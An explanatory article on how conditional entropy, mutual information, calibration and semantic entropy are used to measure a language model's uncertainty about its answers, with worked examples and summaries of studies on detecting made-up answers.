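# Conditional entropy and mutual information as measures of a language model's certainty about its answers

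## What do entropy and mutual information say about an answer?

Conditional entropy and mutual information come from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication that Claude Shannon set out in 1948. They apply directly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these models produce text by computing probabilities for what comes next. Conditional entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers to a question. Mutual information measures how much that spread shrinks, on average, when we learn another fact, such as the reasoning the model wrote before it answered, or which of several plausible sets of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) the model is running on.

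Researchers use these quantities to flag answers that a model may have made up, to stop reasoning once it no longer helps, and to choose the examples most worth labeling by hand. The first two uses assume that a narrow spread of probability across answers is related to correctness, which the definitions do not guarantee.

### From tokens to answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

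p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

An answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The third token is a marker that ends the answer. Without it, the probability of "Paris" would also include the probability of "Paris, Texas" and every other text that begins with "Paris".

Many current models write out reasoning, z, before they answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, write the probability of the two together as p(z, y|x) = p(z|x) × p(y|x, z). The probability of the answer alone is then a sum over every piece of reasoning the model could have written:

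p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x, z)

Suppose a word problem has three candidate answers, and the model can reason about it in only two ways, by setting up an equation or by making a rough estimate.

| Reasoning | Probability of the reasoning | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Estimate | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Averaged over both | | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

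The bottom row is the model's answer distribution given only the question. Zhou and colleagues distinguish it from the distribution that the same model produces when it must answer without thinking, which can be quite different. They also note that nobody can compute the sum for a real model, because it runs over all possible reasoning texts. In practice, one estimates it by sampling. The same construction works partway through the reasoning. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines the answer distribution after the first k steps as a sum over all the ways the reasoning might continue.

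### Surprisal, entropy and mutual information

The surprisal of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability:

h(y|x) = −ln p(y|x)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Answers A, B and C have surprisals of 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30 nats. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) gives the reasons for using a logarithm: rarer events carry more information, small changes in probability make small changes in information, and the information from independent events adds up. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the surprisal of an answer is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

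Entropy is average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by its own probability. For the answers to one question it is

H(Y|X=x) = −Σ_y p(y|x) ln p(y|x)

and in the example this comes to 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.80 nats. Dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts nats to bits, the unit for logarithms to base 2, and gives 1.16 bits. The lowest possible value is zero, when one answer has all the probability. With three answers the highest is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, when they are equally likely. Raising e to the entropy gives a more intuitive scale: e^0.80 is about 2.2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it faced an even choice among 2.2 answers. The formula contains the probabilities and nothing else. Move the 0.7 from answer A to answer C and the 0.1 from C to A, and the entropy stays at 0.80 whatever the right answer is.

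Now suppose that someone reads the reasoning before seeing the answer. The equation leaves an answer entropy of 0.33 nats and the estimate leaves 1.08. Weighted by how often each occurs, the average is 0.63 nats, which is the conditional entropy of the answer given the reasoning. The fall from 0.80 to 0.63 is the mutual information between reasoning and answer, 0.17 nats for this question. In general, for two random quantities Y and Z,

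I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = Σ_{y,z} p(y,z) ln [ p(y,z) / (p(y) p(z)) ]

The second form follows from writing both entropies as sums over pairs (y, z) and merging the logarithms. It shows that mutual information is symmetric, so the answer carries exactly as much information about the reasoning as the reasoning does about the answer. Mutual information is zero when the two are independent and, for discrete outcomes, never exceeds the entropy of either. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, present it as the expected value of an experiment. A baker who is unsure which of four flavourings makes the best cake collects ratings from the family, and the mutual information between the best flavouring and the ratings is how much the baker can expect the ratings to reduce that uncertainty.

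Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty over all possible outcomes. It is never negative, but a particular outcome can increase uncertainty. If we learn that the model estimated, our uncertainty rises from 0.80 nats to 1.08. Kirsch and Gal (2021), in *A Practical & Unified Notation for Information-Theoretic Quantities in ML*, call the reduction in uncertainty from one observed outcome its information gain, which here is −0.28 nats.

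The chain rule helps distinguish the entropy of everything the model writes from the entropy of its answer, which are often confused. It states that the entropy of two things together is the entropy of one plus the conditional entropy of the other given the first. The choice between equation and estimate has an entropy of 0.67 nats, and the answer has a conditional entropy of 0.63 nats given that choice. Reasoning and answer together therefore have 0.67 + 0.63 = 1.30 nats, much more than the answer alone. Differences in wording can also add entropy when the model gives only an answer, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as two outcomes until somebody groups them by meaning.

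### One question or the average over questions

The expression H(Y|X=x) refers to a single question. Drop the "=x" and the meaning changes:

H(Y|X) = Σ_x p(x) H(Y|X=x)

Conditional entropy is an average over questions. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls the value for a single question "realized conditional entropy", but most papers use "conditional entropy" for both. The term can also confuse readers who know some probability theory. Conditional entropy is a single number, as *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) points out, while the conditional expectation of Y given X is a random variable, with a different value for each x.

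Suppose a test has two questions, each with two possible answers. On one question, the model puts all its probability on a single answer, so the entropy is zero. On the other, it splits its probability evenly, so the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The average is 0.35 nats, which describes neither question. The average would be the same if the model split its probability 0.89 to 0.11 on both questions, although it would then be fairly certain about both answers. Someone deciding whether to trust the answer to a particular question therefore needs the entropy for that question, H(Y|X=x), rather than the average.

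The average also depends on p(x), the mix of questions chosen by whoever assembled the test. If nine in ten questions were ones the model answers with certainty, H(Y|X) would drop to 0.07 nats even though the model hadn't changed.

Kirsch and Gal complain that authors often leave the averaging unstated. They propose using capital letters for quantities one averages over and lowercase letters for quantities one has observed. Few papers are that strict. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, Simeone and Romano (2025) warn that one of their formulas abuses the notation, since it has a fixed dataset and fixed weights where the definition calls for random variables. This does little harm if readers can tell which letters stand for fixed quantities.

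### What is random?

All these formulas need a probability distribution. In principle, a network with fixed weights is a deterministic function that always gives the same probabilities for the same text, so the randomness must come from somewhere else. For any mutual information, it therefore helps to ask which two variables it relates and what it is conditioned on.

The entropy of a model's answers and the mutual information between them depend on what is held fixed, even when the questions and answers are the same. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and, in a separate conversation, for the city where Australia's parliament sits. If the weights and both questions are fixed and only the sampling of tokens varies, the two answers are independent and their mutual information is zero. If the questions and training data are fixed but the weights that training produces can vary,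 the mutual information is positive. A training run that yields "Canberra" to one question will probably yield it to the other, so each answer is evidence about the weights and therefore about the other answer. Computing this mutual information would require averaging over many training runs. If the weights, the questions and the random numbers that drive the sampling are all fixed, every entropy is zero.

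An entropy estimated from sampled answers depends on the decoding settings as well as the model. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token. If A, B and C are single tokens, the output is always A and has zero entropy, although the predictive distribution is still 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.80 nats. Sampling at a temperature T raises each token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At temperature 1, the samples follow the model's own distribution. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most probable token. At 0.5, the example becomes roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, with an entropy of 0.35 nats.

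Greedy decoding is less deterministic in practice than in theory. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because rounding makes the result of a long addition depend on the order of the terms, and that order changes with the number of requests the server is processing together. When Horace He replaced the routines responsible with versions that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 responses were identical.

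The effect can be large for models that reason at length, because changing one early token changes the text that follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, under greedy decoding, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% and its response length by 9,000 tokens when only the batch size and the number and type of processors changed.

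Counting outputs of this kind would be a poor way to estimate entropy. A split of 992 to 8 has an entropy of 0.05 nats. But tiny rounding errors can change the greedy choice only where the top two tokens are almost tied, so the model's distribution at that point was probably split almost evenly between them, with an entropy nearer 0.7 nats.

### The model's distribution and the right answer

Everything so far concerns the probabilities that the model computes. To compare them with the world one needs a second distribution, r, for the answers that actually occur. Cross-entropy is the average surprisal under the model when the outcomes come from r:

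H(r‖p) = −Σ_y r(y|x) ln p(y|x)

It is never smaller than the entropy of r itself. The excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions agree:

KL(r‖p) = Σ_y r(y|x) ln [ r(y|x) / p(y|x) ] = H(r‖p) − H(r)

(Mutual information is a special case. It is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two quantities and the distribution they would have if they were independent.)

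The basic training of a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text, minimises cross-entropy. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues explain that the entropy of the training text does not depend on the weights, so lowering the cross-entropy amounts to pulling the model's distribution p towards r, the distribution of what people wrote, mistakes included. They define correctness separately, through the set of valid answers to a question, and stress that the model's entropies are defined without using that set.

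If exactly one answer to the word problem is right, the distribution r puts probability 1 on it, and the cross-entropy is the surprisal of that answer: 0.36 nats if it is A, 1.61 if it is B and 2.30 if it is C. The model's entropy is 0.80 nats whichever answer is right. A model that gives probability 0.99 to a wrong answer and 0.01 to the right one has an entropy of only 0.06 nats.

Calibration would connect a model's entropy to how often its answers are right. A model is calibrated if, among the questions on which its leading answer has probability 0.7, that answer is right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. If the probabilities of the other answers also match how often they are right, entropy gives the average surprisal of the right answers. For example, over a thousand questions with answer probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the leading answer would be right about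 700 times, the second about 200 times and the third about 100 times. The average surprisal of the right answers would then be about 0.80 nats, equal to the entropy.

Calibration is a property of a model on a set of questions, so a single answer can't be calibrated. A model can also be perfectly calibrated without being good at answering the questions. For example, a model that gives 0.25 to each option of every four-way multiple-choice question is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't indicate which option is correct.

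Whether real models are calibrated depends on their training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations on models from four families, with up to about 70 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each mathematics or trivia question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared the share of the largest group with how often that group was right. Nearly all base models, which are trained only to predict the next token, were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones.

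Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that training causes a model's confidence to match its accuracy. If a model were 70% confident on questions it answered correctly 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from its leading answers would lower its training loss, so training should already have made that shift. The argument requires that the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first token, which is plausible for questions about capital cities but much less so for long calculations. It also requires training on cross-entropy, but developers usually finish training a model with other methods that reward preferred or correct responses.

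The measurements fit this explanation. Models given such further training were often overconfident, while base models that reasoned step by step through school mathematics were underconfident. The base models' most common answer was almost always right, but only a weak plurality of samples gave it. Only one of the three steps in the theory behind the explanation has a full proof, so the measured pattern is better supported than the theory.

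*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on average, but calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by 13.1%. Formatting the questions as a chat raised calibration error by another 2.7%.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

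A model can be evenly split between two answers because the question has two good answers, or because the model never learned which one is right. The first case is usually called aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, summarize the traditional view that epistemic uncertainty comes from the model not knowing something and can be reduced, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from fundamentally unclear data and cannot. Answer entropy combines the two. The standard attempt to separate them uses the mutual information between weights and answer, on the idea that plausible sets of weights will produce different predictions where knowledge is missing.

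The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which seems purely random until someone measures the coin's exact physical state. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a widely used survey, also warns against treating the labels as absolute. When a user asks a chatbot an ambiguous question, the uncertainty looks aleatoric if the chatbot has to answer immediately and epistemic if it can ask what the user meant.

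Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on what data is available to reduce it. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small construction. Someone tosses a coin once and hides the result. The answers to the training questions are all fresh coin flips unrelated to the hidden one, while the test question asks for the hidden result. More training data of the same kind would never reduce the uncertainty about the hidden coin, but a single labelled example of a question about it would remove that uncertainty completely. The mutual-information measure counts all of this uncertainty, ln 2 nats, as epistemic, but none of it is epistemic under the common definition, which covers only what more training data would remove. Young proposes splitting epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only data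 from a different source can remove.

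## How can answer entropy be estimated when answers are free text?

The entropy in the word problem above was easy to calculate because there were only three candidate answers, but a free-text question has far more. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that the number grows exponentially with length. A model can quickly compute the probability of any one text, but no computer can do this for all of them. Practical methods therefore estimate entropy from a sample of answers, usually about ten.

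### Sampling whole texts

Because entropy is average surprisal, one can sample M answers from the model and average their surprisals:

H(Y|X=x) ≈ −(1/M) Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ|x)

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, which replaces the exact sum with an average over random draws. The average needs no weights because probable answers already appear more often in the sample. It estimates the entropy over complete texts, or sequence entropy, and it is unbiased, meaning that estimates from many repeated samples average out to the true value. A single estimate can still be far off because improbable texts have the largest surprisals, so they can dominate the average, and a small sample may miss them altogether.

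Sequence entropy also tends to rise with length, because every extra token adds surprisal. A model that answers in full sentences will usually have a higher sequence entropy than one that answers in single words, even if it is no less sure of the facts. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides each answer's surprisal by its number of tokens before averaging. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that this makes scores comparable across prompts that produce answers of different lengths.

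A three-token answer with token probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36 and a surprisal of 1.02 nats, or 0.34 nats per token. Dividing by the length replaces the answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, 0.71. The result is no longer the entropy of any distribution over answers, because the replacement values can sum to more than 1. If two answers each had probability 0.36, for example, their replacement values would add up to 1.42.

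In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) interpret length normalisation as assuming that uncertainty does not depend on an answer's length. They concede that it has little theoretical justification, despite some empirical success. In experiments by Kuhn and colleagues, length normalisation made a large difference on a dataset with both short and long reference answers, but no difference on one where nearly all the reference answers were a word or a short phrase.

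### From texts to meanings

Even a perfect estimate of sequence entropy would count differences in wording as uncertainty. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" as follows (example adapted from Kuhn and colleagues).

| Text | Probability of the text | Meaning | Probability of the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.5 | Paris | 0.9 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.4 | Paris | (same cluster) |
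| "Rome" | 0.1 | Rome | 0.1 |
| Entropy | 0.94 nats | | 0.33 nats |

By the chain rule, the difference of 0.62 nats is the entropy of the wording given the meaning. It does not measure the model's uncertainty about the capital of France.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, leaves it out. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Test pairs of answers for mutual entailment. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.
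3. Put answers that entail each other into the same cluster.
4. Add up the probabilities of the texts in each cluster.
5. Compute the entropy of the cluster probabilities.

The entailment test has to include the question, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing. Kuhn and colleagues ran the test with a small language model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. Farquhar and colleagues, who published a revised version of the method in *Nature*, used GPT-3.5 instead. To save time, the program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none matches.

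### How should the clusters be weighted?

The quantity to estimate is

SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c|x) ln p(c|x), where p(c|x) = Σ_{y∈c} p(y|x)

and c runs over every meaning the model could express. A sample contains only some of them. To deal with this, Kuhn and colleagues print the estimator

SE(x) ≈ −(1/|C|) Σᵢ ln p(Cᵢ|x)

where |C| is the number of clusters in the sample, and they describe it as unbiased. It isn't. The formula gives every cluster the same weight, however often the model produces it. In the Paris example, with both meanings found and their probabilities exactly right, it gives (0.105 + 2.303)/2 = 1.20 nats. The true value is 0.33, and no distribution over two outcomes can exceed 0.69.

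Averaging over sampled answers instead of clusters would fix the formula. Nine draws in ten would then contribute 0.105 nats and the tenth 2.303, for an average of 0.33. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses this form and counts a repeated answer every time it occurs. It computes each cluster's probability by summing the probabilities of the sampled texts in that cluster. This omits paraphrases that weren't sampled, so its surprisals will tend to be too high.

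In the *Nature* version, Farquhar and colleagues instead divide each cluster's probability by the total for all the clusters found, then put the results into the ordinary entropy formula. If the sample contains all three texts, this gives the correct 0.33 nats. They need the division because they also normalise for length, which can make the cluster "probabilities" add up to more than one.

The sum in step 4 should include each distinct text once. Suppose ten samples are five "Paris", four "It's Paris" and one "Rome". Adding a text's probability every time it appears would give Paris a score of 4.1 and Rome 0.1. The entropy would drop to 0.11 nats because common answers would be weighted by both their probability and their frequency.

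Farquhar and colleagues also propose a count-based version, discrete semantic entropy, in which a cluster's probability is its share of the samples. It works with services that return text but no probabilities. It also suits models that reason before answering, because sampling new reasoning each time and counting the final answers averages over the reasoning. The probability-weighted version would need p(y|x), which nobody can compute for such a model.

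The count-based and probability-based versions usually agree when both are available. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2026) compared the two sets of cluster probabilities and found that the KL divergence between them was nearly always well below 0.01. Using probabilities helped mainly when a very rare meaning turned up in a small sample, because counting then gave that meaning far too much weight.

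### The first experiments

Most evaluations of semantic entropy test how well it detects wrong answers. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC ranges from 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance to 1 for a perfect score.

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, an early family of open models, at sizes up to 30 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers to each of about 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 questions about supplied passages from CoQA. With the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, while counting the distinct meanings reached 0.79 and 0.66. The ten answers had 3.89 distinct meanings on average for TriviaQA questions the model got wrong, and 1.89 for those it got right. AUROC depends only on how a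 score ranks the questions, so a score can do well without being an entropy.

The 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five datasets, using 400 questions from each. They sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1 to compute the entropy, then judged a separate answer sampled at temperature 0.1, which is close to the model's first choice. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for length-normalised sequence entropy and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. Neither study shows that semantic entropy can catch an error the model repeats in every sample. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions.

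Semantic entropy has not outperformed sequence entropy in every study. McCabe and colleagues compared eleven scores on five somewhat newer models with up to 12 billion parameters, and ranked the scores by how often each beat the others. An entropy over texts, without clustering, ranked third or fourth, while both versions of semantic entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh. The two studies differ in their models, datasets and details of the scores, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

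### What small samples miss

Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.9 and "Rome" with probability 0.1, so the true entropy is 0.33 nats. If we draw five samples, all five will be "Paris" 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the entropy estimated from the counts will be zero. The estimate is sometimes too high, as when one "Rome" among the five gives 0.50 nats. The average estimate over all possible sets of five samples is 0.22 nats, about a third too low.

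Weighting by probability does not fix this. If only one meaning appears in the sample, dividing by the total gives that meaning a probability of one, whatever its original probability.

The Miller–Madow correction, a standard remedy in statistics, adds a term that depends on the number of meanings in the sample, k:

H_MM = H_count + (k − 1)/(2M)

With four "Paris" and one "Rome", the correction adds 0.1 and raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.60. With five "Paris", it adds nothing, because k is 1. The average over all samples therefore rises only from 0.22 to 0.26. If one knew that there were two possible meanings and added 0.1 every time, the average would be 0.32, which is almost exactly right. The correction is too small on average because it doesn't count the meanings that the sample missed.

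McCabe and colleagues try to estimate that number, which they call the semantic alphabet size. They borrow from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey failed to find. If many of the species in a survey turned up only once, there are probably others that did not turn up at all. With f₁ meanings seen exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the alphabet size is

S = kM/(M − f₁)

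Four "Paris" and one "Rome" give S = 2 × 5/4 = 2.5. The formula breaks down when every answer has a different meaning, and it finds nothing missing when no meaning occurs just once. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate, which comes from the graded entailment scores between answers and can detect partial disagreement. They take the larger of the two, or the second alone where the first breaks down. The ratio C = k/S then scales down the observed shares p̂ᵢ in a corrected entropy:

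H = −Σᵢ C p̂ᵢ ln(C p̂ᵢ) / [1 − (1 − C p̂ᵢ)^M]

The denominator is the estimated chance that meaning i appears in the sample. Dividing by it gives extra weight to rare meanings, to make up for similar ones that the sample missed. With the Good–Turing estimate alone, a sample of four "Paris" answers and one "Rome" gives 0.79 nats, which is much too high, and a sample of five "Paris" answers still gives zero. The average over all possible samples is 0.32 nats, so the correction removes nearly all the bias but makes individual estimates vary more.

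McCabe and colleagues tested the full method by comparing estimates from ten samples with semantic entropy computed from 100. The corrected estimates had the lowest mean squared error for all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The error fell from 2.04 to 0.73 for a Mistral model on biomedical questions, and from 0.09 to 0.06 for a Gemma model on questions where there was little to correct. The 100-sample reference is also uncorrected, but its bias should be much smaller.

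The correction also improved error detection, raising the entropy to fourth or fifth of the eleven scores. But two estimates of alphabet size, the one based on graded entailment scores and the combined one, detected errors better on their own than this more accurate entropy did, and both ranked in the top four. The Good–Turing estimate and a plain count of the meanings ranked between seventh and eleventh.

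*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) found the same gap with a different correction, which searches for a value of the missing probability that matches the amount a sample of that size would be expected to miss. In simulations with ten draws from a uniform distribution over more than ten outcomes, it cut the typical error from 1.39 to 0.49 nats. At detecting wrong answers from language models, most of the corrected estimators had higher AUROCs than semantic entropy, but five of them, including SENECA, were within 0.00055 of one another. An estimate of the number of meanings again had the highest AUROC.

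Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, make better use of the probabilities by adding up those of the different sampled texts that share a meaning, which gives a lower bound on the probability of that meaning. If a sample contains "Paris" with probability 0.5 and "It's Paris" with probability 0.4, all other meanings together have probability at most 0.1. Their method starts from a broad range of possible distributions over meanings, rules out those that violate these limits, and averages the entropy over the rest, weighted by how well they fit the counts. It estimates from 200 training questions how many meanings to expect.

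They tested three models on four datasets. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the twelve combinations.

| Estimator | 2 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Count-based | 0.677 | 0.765 |
| Probability-weighted | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Probability-weighted, length-normalised | 0.685 | 0.765 |
| Ciosek and colleagues' estimator | 0.749 | 0.781 |

Using raw probabilities improves results with two samples but worsens them with five. The new estimator scores highest in both columns, though its advantage shrinks quickly as the sample grows. It can also be used to adjust the number of answers sampled per question, stopping early when the estimate is precise. Ciosek and colleagues report that this estimator needs 59% as many samples as the 2024 method to reach the same AUROC.

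### Kernel, structural and evidential variants

Clustering treats two answers as either the same or different, but some answers partly agree, such as "1998" and "1 October 1998". Several newer methods allow for degrees of similarity.

*Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) puts the similarities between answers into a matrix, scales it so that its diagonal adds up to one, and computes the von Neumann entropy, −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ, from its eigenvalues λᵢ. For two sampled answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is zero if the answers mean the same thing (s = 1), 0.33 nats if s = 0.8, and 0.69 nats if they have nothing in common (s = 0). In the usual implementation, the similarities come from entailment labels, with a neutral pair counting half as much as an entailing one. The method ranked between first and third in McCabe and colleagues' comparison, level with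 the best estimate of alphabet size. Its values depend on how one turns labels into similarities, so they are harder to interpret than an entropy over meanings.

*SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the structural variant. It links the sampled answers in a network, where the strength of each link is the probability that one answer entails the other plus half the probability that the pair is neutral. It then searches for the tree of nested groups that gives the shortest description of a random walk on the network. Answers that form an orderly hierarchy have a short description and so get a low score. In tests of four models on five short-answer datasets and two models on two long-answer datasets, the paper reports better results than the baselines, which included semantic entropy and the kernel method.

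Zhao and colleagues also prove that their measure generalises semantic entropy, but only in the sense that for any clustering, one can build some network whose one-level structural entropy equals the semantic entropy. The proof builds that network from the clusters. In a network of ten identical answers, the one-level formula gives log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, although the semantic entropy is zero. They treat the result as a relative score.

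Evidential methods deal with the answers that a sample misses. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (2025) uses the total probability of unobserved answers as a standalone measure of uncertainty. By the paper's own account, this measure ignores how probability is divided among the observed answers. If a model gave "Paris" and "Rome" a probability of one half each, its score would be zero once both had been sampled. The unobserved probability also includes new wordings of meanings already in the sample, which could make up most of it when answers are long.

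*Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) accounts for unobserved answers using evidence theory, which can assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among the members. The method assigns the probability of unobserved answers to complete ignorance, and related answers in the sample, such as a date and a year, can share belief. The paper reports a significant improvement over earlier entropy methods.

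### Clustering errors

If the entailment test wrongly separates "Paris" from "It's Paris", the entropy in the example rises from 0.33 to 0.94 nats. If it wrongly merges "Rome" with "Paris", the entropy falls to zero. Because wrong splits raise the estimate and small samples lower it, the two errors can cancel and make an estimate look accurate.

Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found that their test for whether answers have the same meaning was right 92.7% of the time on trivia and 95.5% on questions about a passage. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found clustering by a large language model to be about 94% accurate for short factual answers. McCabe and colleagues got lower figures on questions chosen to have several right answers. Where the sampled answers had more than one meaning, a small entailment model agreed with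 a human on 85% of all pairs of answers, and GPT-4o-mini agreed on 84%.

Some of these disagreements have no correct resolution, because whether two answers mean the same thing depends on what the person asking wants to know. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave the full date and others just the year. Since the year does not entail the date, the method put them in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer as probably made up.

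For very short answers, comparing the text directly can work better than entailment clustering. *Anchor and Check* (2026) first matched answers by their exact text, after removing trivial differences, then repeated two question-answering tasks with entailment clustering. This lowered the AUROC of every method that relies on agreement between answers by 1.1 to 2.6 points. The authors inspected 200 pairs that the entailment model had merged and found that 8% were clearly wrong.

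Yu and Liu (2026), in *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments*, study how accurately entropy can be estimated with an unreliable test of whether two answers share a meaning. In their model, the test declares two answers equivalent with probability q + Δ if they share a meaning and q if they do not. There are at most K meanings, and Δ is too small to sort individual answers reliably by meaning, but the overall pattern of verdicts can still be enough to estimate the entropy. If s of the meanings can be rare, with s at least 2, the best achievable worst-case squared error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/s), where N = M^K Δ^(2K−2). Halving this error requires four times the N when two meanings can be rare, and sixteen times when four can.

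These results apply to tests far weaker than the entailment models people use. They also assume that errors on different pairs are independent, but a test that wrongly treats a full date and its year as different meanings will probably make the same error on similar pairs. Still, the results show that rare meanings are the main obstacle, as they are when the test is perfect but there are too few samples.

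### Temperature

An entropy estimate describes the distribution that produced the samples, so sampling below temperature 1 lowers the estimate. Sampling at one temperature and computing surprisals at another generally gives the entropy of neither distribution. For example, if "Paris" and "Rome" are single tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, sampling at 0.5 and averaging the surprisals for temperature 1 gives 0.13 nats, while the entropy is 0.33 nats at temperature 1 and 0.07 at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues sample at temperature 1 but exclude the least probable tokens, so strictly speaking they estimate the entropy of a trimmed distribution.

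The best temperature for detecting errors can differ from 1. Kuhn and colleagues got their highest AUROC on trivia questions at a temperature of 0.5. Higher temperatures made the answers more varied, which helps to reveal alternatives, but also less accurate.

In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) fit the temperature to a set of questions with known answers. On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they found that a single fitted temperature improved both the calibration of the cluster probabilities and how well semantic entropy identified errors. It outperformed commonly used fixed temperatures and more elaborate methods that adjust each token separately. Because the fitting uses information about right answers, the resulting entropy is that of an adjusted distribution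 rather than the model's original one.

### Long answers and the cost of sampling

Two long answers rarely mean exactly the same thing. If ten sampled biographies each mention different facts, they form ten clusters, and the count-based entropy reaches its maximum of ln 10 = 2.30 nats even if every fact is correct.

Farquhar and colleagues split an answer into factual claims and score each one. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, averaged over the questions. Regenerating each sentence would not have worked, because the new sentence might be about the person's family where the old one was about their job. The scores identified false claims better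 than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was true. Zhao and colleagues skip the extra questions and check which claims each sampled answer supports. Both methods estimate uncertainty for each claim but give no single entropy for the whole answer.

Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one answer. Clustering them takes up to 45 comparisons, each in both directions, though the entailment model that makes them is usually much smaller than the model under test. McCabe and Huang's experiments with five models and six datasets took 30 to 35 hours of GPU time, plus about three days of clustering on an ordinary processor. Larger samples do not always help. *Anchor and Check* found that semantic entropy from ten samples was no better at detecting errors than semantic entropy from five. Even five samples take a lot of compute when a model writes thousands of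 tokens of reasoning before each answer, which is a good reason to look for scores that need only one.

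## When can the log-probability of one answer stand in for entropy?

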